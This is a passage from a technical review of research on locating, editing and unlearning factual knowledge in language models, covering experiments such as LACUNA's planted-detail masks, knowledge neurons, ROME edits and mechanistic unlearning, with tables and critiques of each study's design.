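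Suppose unlearning changes two weights inside the mask by 0.9 and 0.3, and three outside it by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six pairs with one weight from each side. The 0.9 change is larger than all three outside changes, and the 0.3 change is larger than two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the method had changed all five weights equally, every pair would be a tie and the AUC would be 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold for what counts as a change or on the size of the mask.

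Boglioni and colleagues also tried scores based on whether unlearning reversed the change that planting the details had made, and scores that compared unlearning's changes with those the same method made to a model without the planted details. They reported whichever score gave the highest AUC.

Boglioni and colleagues tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT, uses a formula to rewrite MLP output matrices in layers 4 to 8. MemFlex uses gradients to choose the modules in which the unwanted and wanted information differ most, and trains only those. SimNPO uses gradient descent to make the unwanted answers less likely, without restricting which weights change. For comparison, they built OracleGrad, which raises the loss on unwanted answers and lowers it on wanted ones, but can change only the weights in the true forget mask. The table shows the results for email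 addresses. Accuracy is the percentage of answer tokens that match the true address or other detail.

| | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO | OracleGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B: accuracy on details to forget | 63.2 | 36.8 | 17.7 | 1.6 |
| 1B: accuracy on details to keep | 58.8 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1B: AUC | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.515 | 0.915 |
| 7B: accuracy on details to forget | 37.1 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
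| 7B: accuracy on details to keep | 69.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 7B: AUC | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.512 | 0.911 |

SimNPO made the model forget most of each address and retain everything it was supposed to keep, but it changed weights inside and outside the mask almost indiscriminately. Good results on the forget and retain questions are therefore no evidence that an unlearning method changed the weights where training had put the information.

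SimNPO harmed the model's other knowledge more than OracleGrad did. In the 7B model, SimNPO lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 28.8 points, compared with 1.5 for OracleGrad. But using the true mask didn't always make the model forget the most. For phone numbers, the 7B model still matched 11.0% of the tokens after OracleGrad, but only 1.1% after SimNPO.

### Whether the forgotten details came back

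The case for precision rests mainly on a test of whether the forgotten details could be recovered. Boglioni and colleagues trained each unlearned model further on questions about other invented people, whose details were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then asked the model for the forgotten details up to 200 times per person and counted how many of the 100 people had at least one detail revealed.

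The attack recovered many email addresses after unlearning with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and fewest after OracleGrad. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that precise unlearning erases information, while imprecise unlearning only obscures it. But for phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as OracleGrad did, even though it changed mostly the wrong weights. The 7B model leaked no phone numbers after unlearning with MemFlex, whose AUC of 0.500 is no better than chance. Precision therefore isn't necessary for resisting this attack, though a stronger one might reveal differences between the methods.

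The email result also doesn't show that the location made the difference. OracleGrad and SimNPO differ in their objectives as well as in which weights they may change, and OracleGrad changes far fewer. The experiment lacks a control that runs OracleGrad with the same objective but confines it to a random 15% of the weights that doesn't overlap with the true mask. If that version resisted recovery equally well, OracleGrad's advantage would come from its objective or from restricting the edit, not from finding the information.

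Lee and colleagues used this control, but they applied it to the models' behaviour straight after unlearning. Their results and LACUNA's are compatible. Suppose we make the toy model forget that Paris is in France by having B subtract 3 from the score of "France". The answers would be the same as if we had removed A, so a test of behaviour would find no difference between the two regions. But A would still add its 3, and any later training that weakened B would bring the answer back. Running Lee and colleagues' two versions through a recovery test would show whether this happens in a real model.

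### How far the masks resemble natural storage

OracleGrad can change only weights inside the mask, which guarantees a high AUC, so the AUC doesn't measure its ability to find where knowledge is stored. The AUC is 0.915 rather than 1 presumably because some weights in the mask didn't change. If weights are scored by how much they changed, this AUC means that about 83% of the weights in the mask changed and the rest tied with the weights outside.

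The low scores also arise partly because the masks are scattered. Every layer, matrix, row and column has about the same proportion of its weights in the forget mask, so a method that chooses whole layers or matrices, as AlphaEdit and MemFlex do, will score about 0.5 however well it chooses. SimNPO could in principle change each weight separately, but its gradients do little to single out the masked weights. For a single token, the gradient is an outer product of two vectors and can't follow a scattered pattern. Summing over many tokens allows more complicated patterns, but there is no obvious reason for them to favour the masked weights, since training would have changed the other weights too if the mask hadn't prevented it. A score near 0.5 shows that SimNPO changed many weights that never received the planted details, but not that it or any other method would miss a location that followed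 the model's structure.

Natural storage probably follows that structure to some extent, since layers behave so differently in removal and grafting experiments. Boglioni and colleagues could have built a test with storage of this kind, because in early trials they also made masks out of whole attention heads and neurons, and the models memorised the details about as well as with scattered weights. They chose scattered weights because these require no assumptions about a model's architecture.

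The kind of text a model memorises may affect localisation as much as where the model stores it. Ghosal and colleagues trained small models on stories in which some text recurred 128 times. In one version the repeated text was a random string of tokens, and in the other it was an ordinary story. Integrated gradients could remove the random strings with little damage, but it was much less successful with the stories. They attribute this to the model memorising natural text partly through the same mechanisms it uses for language in general. *Guess or Recall?* cites similar evidence from Huang, Yang and Potts that a memorised paragraph depends on many triggers spread through the text. A licence number is more like a random string than like the fact that Paris is in France, so results for planted numbers may make localisation look easier than it is for ordinary facts.

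The planted details may also not have stayed entirely inside their masks. More than half of the training tokens were ordinary text that could change any weight. This text couldn't teach the model an invented person's email address, but other weights could have adapted to work with the masked ones, as they did in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment. Shilov and colleagues found little leakage, but that is only partly reassuring because LACUNA, unlike their method, didn't switch off the masked weights during training on unrelated text. Researchers could check directly by resetting the masked weights to their values before planting and counting how many addresses the model could still produce.

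### Adding a hyper-network editor

*LACUNA* includes no hyper-network editors, so its experiment doesn't directly test the 2021 proposal to use such an editor's updates to find where a model stores knowledge. But its models and masks would make that test fairly simple to run.

Researchers would train an editor like KnowledgeEditor on the 1B model to replace one person's email address with another address while leaving everyone else's details unchanged. The editor could change every eligible matrix but would have no access to the masks. Researchers would then apply it to people not used to train the editor and compute each update's AUC against the mask for that person's group.

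The other five masks serve as controls because they are equally large, equally scattered, and contain the same kinds of detail about other people. If the editor's changes match the right group's mask no better than the other five, the editor isn't finding where training wrote that person's details. Repeating the calculation for the raw gradient would show how much of any match the editor had learned and how much was already present in its input.

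The masks would have to change first. KnowledgeEditor scales whole rows and columns, and MEND's update for each token is an outer product, so scattered masks would keep both near 0.5 for reasons unrelated to storage. Masks of whole neurons would test them fairly, and HiEdit, which selects matrices, should be tested with masks of whole matrices. GRADIEND, the method in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, has a decoder with a separate learned number for every weight, so it could match a scattered mask. But it is trained to reproduce gradients, so it would first need an objective that rewards successful edits.

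A high AUC for the right group would be the first direct evidence that a hyper-network's updates can show where a model stores something, at least for planted details. An AUC near 0.5 together with successful edits would show that the editor can change the answer without singling out the weights where training wrote it. A second experiment could test whether the location matters to the edit itself by training separate editors, each confined to one group's mask, and having them all edit the same people. If the editor with the right mask did no better than the others, even after further training that could bring back the old addresses, there would be little reason for an editor to target the weights where training wrote them.

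## Whether a fact has one fixed location

The email addresses planted for *LACUNA* have a known location because the experimenters chose it. The training of GPT-2 and Llama did not restrict where they could store a fact such as Paris being in France. These models may use different parameters for the fact depending on how someone asks about it, or use the same parameters for thousands of other facts. Further training may also change which parameters matter. A method that ranks parameters will put some of them at the top even if the fact has no single fixed location.

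### Applying the knowledge neuron method to grammar

Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons are the best-known attempt to tie single facts to a handful of neurons. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar to test whether it finds anything specific to facts. They took 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", and searched BERT for the neurons responsible for choosing the correct word. Two neurons near the top of the model stood out. The search found one of them for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those", and the other for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of the combinations with "that".

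Switching off the plural neuron made "these", "both" and "several" less likely and most singular words more likely. It also made "scattered" less likely. That word tends to come before plural nouns but doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting", so Niu and colleagues think the neuron reflects which words often occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

These shifts in probability changed only 2.0% to 5.2% of BERT's choices across four sets of sentences. The method also does poorly on facts. Niu and colleagues cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the new answer for 47.86% of CounterFact's facts in the model T5-XL, but only 1.66% in GPT-J.

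They conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use that don't amount to knowledge. Part of their argument is weak, because a model has to store grammar somewhere too. Finding grammar neurons with the same method and in the same layers doesn't show that the neurons it finds for facts hold something other than facts. The small effect on BERT's choices is better evidence. If one neuron held all of BERT's information about plurals, BERT would choose at random without it. The neuron probably adds a little to a choice that many other parameters also support.

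Niu and colleagues also tested whether ROME's edits held when they reversed the relation or used a synonym, both harder tests than rewording. After they edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome as the capital of Canada, it still described Ottawa as the capital when the sentence began with Ottawa. After they edited it to say that people with a toothache should see a lawyer, it still said that people with "tooth pain" should see a dentist. Over 96% of the edits succeeded on the original prompt, but only about a quarter worked for the reversed relation in GPT-2 XL, and a third in Llama 2. For synonyms, 52% worked in GPT-2 XL and 58% in Llama 2.

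The reversal test assumes that the unedited model used one stored record to recall the fact in both directions. If GPT-2 XL had learned "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately, a perfect edit to the first would not change the second. A failed reversal could therefore mean that the edit was superficial, or that the fact never had a single location.

*Darkness Visible* (2026), a more recent replication, applies the knowledge neuron method to 20 prompts in one layer of 3,072 neurons. On average, 7.3 of the 20 top-scoring neurons for a prompt belonged to the same group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the 27 were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, whether the answer was "Berlin" or "Jupiter". Zeroing a prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. The paper's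 explanation is that these neurons promote common function words, and that removing them lets the model output a fact supplied by attention.

That increase is puzzling, because under Dai and colleagues' formula, removing any one neuron with a positive score must lower the probability. Either the ranking included neurons with negative scores, or the neurons interact so strongly that removing 20 together has the opposite effect to removing one. In both cases, the scores would be a poor guide to where a fact is stored. But *Darkness Visible* leaves open whether the same holds for BERT, the model Dai and colleagues studied, which reads text in both directions.

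### How the wording of a question changes the location

Dai and colleagues dealt with differences between wordings by keeping only the neurons that many wordings shared. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured how much those differences matter. They found the knowledge neurons for each wording of a fact separately and computed

consistency = (neurons found for more than one wording) / (neurons found for any wording)

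Suppose three wordings of a fact give the neuron sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8}. Only one of the eight neurons, neuron 1, appears in two sets, so the consistency is 1/8, or 0.125.

Chen, Cao and colleagues counted a fact as inconsistent only if its consistency score fell below a low cut-off in each of three versions of the neuron search. By this standard, 42% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B. All three versions build on integrated gradients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be. However, even for the facts that passed, the neurons found for different wordings overlapped little. In Llama 3 8B, the average consistency of these facts was between 0.16 and 0.19 under this cut-off.

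The researchers then tried to erase facts by zeroing the weights of the neurons they had found. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, in per cent. The first column of scores shows the success rate on the wording used for the edit, and the last shows the increase in perplexity on ordinary text.

| Facts and neurons erased | Same wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions preserved | Rise in perplexity |
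|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent facts, neurons for one wording | 28 | 30 | 83 | 4 |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons for one wording | 34 | 4 | 90 | 5 |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons for any wording | 36 | 40 | 50 | 105 |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons chosen for consistency | 34 | 30 | 88 | 9 |

For inconsistent facts, removing the neurons for one wording left the model able to answer nearly all the others. Removing the neurons for every wording affected them all, but did a lot of damage elsewhere. Chen, Cao and colleagues conclude that neurons correspond to questions more than to facts, and that attention determines which neurons a question activates. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores, the activations of the question's knowledge neurons fell, while those of the neurons for other wordings hardly changed.

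The last row of the table complicates this conclusion. It uses a new way of choosing neurons, which rewards a high average score across wordings and penalises variation. Editing these neurons erased answers almost as well in other wordings as in the original, with little damage. So the inconsistent facts did have neurons in common across wordings, which searching one wording at a time had missed. Some of the 77% may therefore reflect how the search picks neurons. None of the four selections erased much more than a third of the answers, even in the wording used for the edit, which suggests that most of what produced those answers lay elsewhere.

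### Separate parts for separate tasks

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked whether a language model uses the same store of facts to answer a multiple-choice question about France's capital as it does to answer an open one. If it does, a model that learns a fact through one kind of question should soon be able to use it in any other kind it can already handle. Across 105 saved stages in the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, this did not happen for 47.9% of the combinations of fact and task they could test.

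But the standard for "can already handle" was low. A task counted as learned once the model reliably answered a quarter of the facts in that format, so it could still be failing on the other three quarters. Some of the delays may have come from the model still learning the task, even if it drew on a single store of facts.

Their second experiment used fully trained models. For each combination of fact and task, they trained a mask to find neurons and attention heads that met three conditions. Removing them had to spoil the answer, restoring their activations had to bring the answer back after the name had been hidden, and neither intervention was allowed to affect the same fact in other tasks or other facts in the same task. In a test on countries' official languages, removing the selected parts lowered accuracy on the target by 29% to 89% of its original value, depending on the task, and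 by no more than 8% elsewhere.

This shows that tasks depend on some separate parts, but it can't rule out a shared store. Suppose one group of neurons supplies "Paris" for every kind of question, and a different group passes it on for each kind. Removing the shared neurons would spoil every task, so the third condition would make the mask favor the neurons that pass the answer on. Restoring activations doesn't distinguish a shared store from separate copies, because an activation may contain information computed in earlier layers. The results are therefore stronger evidence for separate routes than for separate copies.

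Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that a model can retrieve a fact through more than one set of layers, even for a single prompt. They processed a name such as "Angela Merkel" through only a few chosen layers and filled in the skipped ones with activations for someone else, such as Bill Gates. If the model still gave Merkel's mother tongue as German, the skipped layers weren't needed. The layers in a sufficient set were often not adjacent, and most facts had at least one alternative set, usually deeper and longer than the one the model used without intervention. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains why edits succeed in places tracing doesn't identify. An edit only has to change a step the answer requires, and that step may prepare the name for a later layer without supplying the fact.

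Some evidence does favor fixed locations. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes "entity cells", single neurons in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B that respond to one person or thing. They respond to aliases, acronyms, misspellings and names in other languages, so their locations don't depend on the exact wording. Suppressing them makes the model forget facts about that entity in particular, and activating just one often makes it recall facts that fit the entity. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other models tested. Since one cell affects many facts about an entity, it probably serves more to retrieve those facts than to store any of them. The paper interprets the cells the same way.

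### Editing through the entity or through the relation

Most editing methods, including ROME, treat a fact as belonging to its subject. In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) also edited facts through the relation, and tested every edit from both the subject side and the relation side. They reasoned that if a model stores (Paris, is located in, France) as one unit, it shouldn't matter which part of the triple the edit goes through.

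Success depended greatly on whether the edit targeted the entity or the relation. When ROME edited the relation in GPT-2 XL, it succeeded on 99.99% of the relation tests but only 27.92% of the entity tests. MEND scored 100% and 22.33% on the same tests. Editing the entity with ROME affected both much more evenly, with 99.93% on the entity tests and 96.12% on the relation tests. GPT-J showed the same imbalance between the two kinds of edit.

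Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that models store entities and relations separately. But if models did, we would expect poor transfer in both directions, and edits to the entity transferred well. Their assumption that changing one part of a triple should determine the others is also doubtful. Someone who learns that Paris is France's largest port, not its capital, still doesn't know which city is the capital. An edit to the relation could therefore leave the entity answer unchanged even in a model that stores the whole triple in one place.

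They also ran causal tracing on 1,207 statements with noise on the words for the relation instead of the subject. Attention in the middle layers and MLPs in the higher layers became important, whereas tracing from the subject usually points to lower MLPs. This is a reason not to treat a single trace as a map of where facts are stored. It's less clear that the trace found a second place where the model stores the fact. Hiding "is located in" removes the information about which relation the prompt is about, and attention has to carry that information to the end of the sentence regardless of what the model stores in its MLPs.

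### Components that change during further training

Anyone who trains only the parts that a method has located assumes that those parts will still matter by the end of training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this on Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They located circuits, which are small sets of weight matrices and the connections between them that reproduce a behaviour. Each connection has an effect I, the change in the output when the experimenter replaces the signal passing along it. To measure how much a circuit changed during fine-tuning, they computed

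distance = Σ |I_after − I_before|

over all the connections.

Circuits changed in every task, even when the researchers used only questions that the model already answered correctly. Attention changed more than the MLPs. When the target was zsRE, for example, attention changed by a distance of 1.20 and the MLPs by 0.41. Both distances were higher for skills such as continuing a repeated pattern.

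Chen, Chen and colleagues describe this as critical components migrating, but the measure can also rise when nothing has moved. Suppose two connections have effects of 0.4 and 0.1. If training doubles both effects, the distance is 0.5, and if training swaps them, it is 0.6, but only the swap changes which connection is more important. Part of the difference may also arise because attention contributes more terms to the sum, since each head has its own matrices while an MLP counts as two.

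Their comparison with random selection is easier to interpret. They trained either 800 located components or 800 random ones with the same ratio of attention to MLP components, and froze the rest. On arithmetic, training the located components had no clear advantage over training the random ones, although both worked better than training the whole model. The table gives the results of two unlearning tests, in per cent. Forgetting is the error rate on the unwanted task, and retention is accuracy on general science questions.

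| Components trained | Biology facts: forgetting | Retention | Pattern copying: forgetting | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5 | 46.7 | 87.3 | 32.4 |
| Random | 71.6 | 44.1 | 95.2 | 35.9 |
| Located | 73.6 | 45.7 | 95.5 | 36.7 |

Localisation helped slightly more with the biology facts, improving forgetting by 2.0 points and retention by 1.6 over random components. Chen, Chen and colleagues call the success of localisation on such tasks an "illusion of effectiveness", because it depends on MLP circuits changing slowly. That slow change is useful for locating facts, though, because a map made before training remains usable if the relevant MLPs stay much the same.

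To show how much it would help to know the later circuit in advance, they fine-tuned the whole model, located the circuit in the result, and used that circuit to choose which components to train. On arithmetic, this gave clearly better results on both the target task and the task the model was meant to retain. The method is impractical for forecasting because it requires the full training run that localisation was supposed to guide. They suggest using gradients to anticipate the change with less computation. Circuits found with a gradient approximation shifted less during later arithmetic training, with a distance of 1.27 compared with 1.42 and 1.55 for two other methods. However, the resulting accuracy was 73%, between the 71% and 74% of the alternatives, so a more stable circuit didn't make the model better at the task.

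### Knowledge that shares its parts with other knowledge

A fact could have a stable location and still be hard to remove if the same parameters also serve other facts. Researchers call this sharing entanglement and have long suspected that it causes much of the damage in unlearning. Testing this requires models that differ in entanglement but learned from the same text. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, 2026) built six such models, each with 254 million parameters, and trained them on English Wikipedia.

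The researchers used the gradient masks of Shilov and colleagues, which direct the updates from biology articles to one attention head and 64 neurons in each layer. They trained one model without the masks and the others with the masks for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. They only wanted to make the model's activations for biology more distinct from those for other subjects, and they never deleted the reserved heads and neurons. Three measures confirmed that the activations became more distinct, with the biggest change between the models that used the masks for 40% and 60% of training.

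Next, they made every model forget biology with three standard methods, none of which used information about the masks. They compared the damage to other subjects when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With two of the methods, the least entangled models had about a quarter as much damage as the ordinary model. With the third, which pushes all the weights away from their starting values, the ordinary model had only 1.3 times as much damage as the least entangled models, and the margins of error overlapped.

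Since the text and the unlearning methods stayed the same, the difference must come from the models. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed more than entanglement. Location is an obvious candidate, because the masks also concentrate biology in a small region. The masked training may also train the rest of the model to work without this region. Unlearning could then damage the region without harming the rest of the model much, even if separating the activations did not help.

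Under any of these explanations, the way a model stores knowledge affects how cleanly someone can remove it. This is consistent with the finding by Lee, Hwang and colleagues that unlearning worked equally well in the true region and a random one. They varied which weights unlearning could change in a given model, while Wybitul and colleagues varied the model. Knowing where knowledge is stored may not help much when it is thoroughly mixed with everything else.

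### Removing facts from the layers that look them up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case that localisation can be useful. It argues that methods like causal tracing fail as a guide to editing because they are based only on the model's output, and so tend to identify the parts that turn a fact into an answer. The model may use other parts to do this when the question format changes. If an earlier stage supplies the fact to all of these parts, changing that stage should affect the answer in every format.

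To find this earlier stage, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. They used 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. The probes' accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and in layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B, so they treated the MLPs in these layers as the ones that look up the sport. For CounterFact, whose answers don't fall into three categories, they first identified the components that write the answer directly, then chose the MLPs that most affect the answer through those components.

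They then fine-tuned only the chosen region to change or remove facts. The table shows the results, in per cent, of trying to make the models forget which athletes play basketball. The first two columns give the models' remaining accuracy on those athletes, so lower is better. MMLU is the broad knowledge test mentioned earlier.

| Region trained | Original format | Multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
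|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

Training the components selected by attribution patching, a faster approximation to causal tracing, removed the sport completely in the original format, but the models still answered 76.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Training the lookup MLPs instead reduced this to 11.0%. Training the whole model reduced it to 19.6%, so most of the improvement over the output-based methods came without any localisation. The random components are a weak control here, because training them hardly changed the answers even in the original format. In the editing experiments, Guo and colleagues reused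 the step size they had chosen for causal tracing instead of tuning it for the random components.

The advantage was larger when they gave 16 or 64 athletes a new sport. Only edits to the lookup MLPs carried over usefully to multiple choice, where they beat the other methods by more than 40 points. This also challenges the idea that a model has a wholly separate copy of each fact for each task. Training in one format changed the answers in another, as we would expect if both formats draw on the same early layers.

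Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested whether the other half came back. As much as 63% of the forgotten information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. In their fuller results, however, training the whole model, all the MLPs, random components or random MLPs was competitive with training the lookup MLPs. The test is therefore stronger evidence that causal tracing chose a bad place to edit than that the lookup layers are a uniquely good one. It didn't distinguish the methods on CounterFact, where no more than 7% came back with any of them.

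Probes gave similar results. They could still read almost every athlete's original sport in the early layers after edits based on the output, but mostly found the new sport after edits to the lookup MLPs. In Gemma-2-9B, though, training everything, all the MLPs or random MLPs did about as well as training the lookup MLPs. Judging the edits with probes is also somewhat circular, because Guo and colleagues had chosen the lookup layers for the sports facts by where probes begin to succeed.

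These results best support one of the five meanings of storage in the first section, the claim that removing a region removes the fact. The most direct evidence is an experiment in which the researchers set some weights to zero without training any. With masks of equal size, every method could stop the models from naming basketball in the original format, but only the mask confined to the lookup MLPs also did so in multiple choice. The answers in both formats must therefore have depended on those MLPs, though the MLPs may only have passed on information from elsewhere. Guo and colleagues also found attention heads above layer 2 that affected how the models represent an athlete's sport, but left them out of the region because earlier research gave the main role to MLPs. The experiments also can't show that training wrote these facts in the lookup layers, because the models learned them in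 ordinary training.
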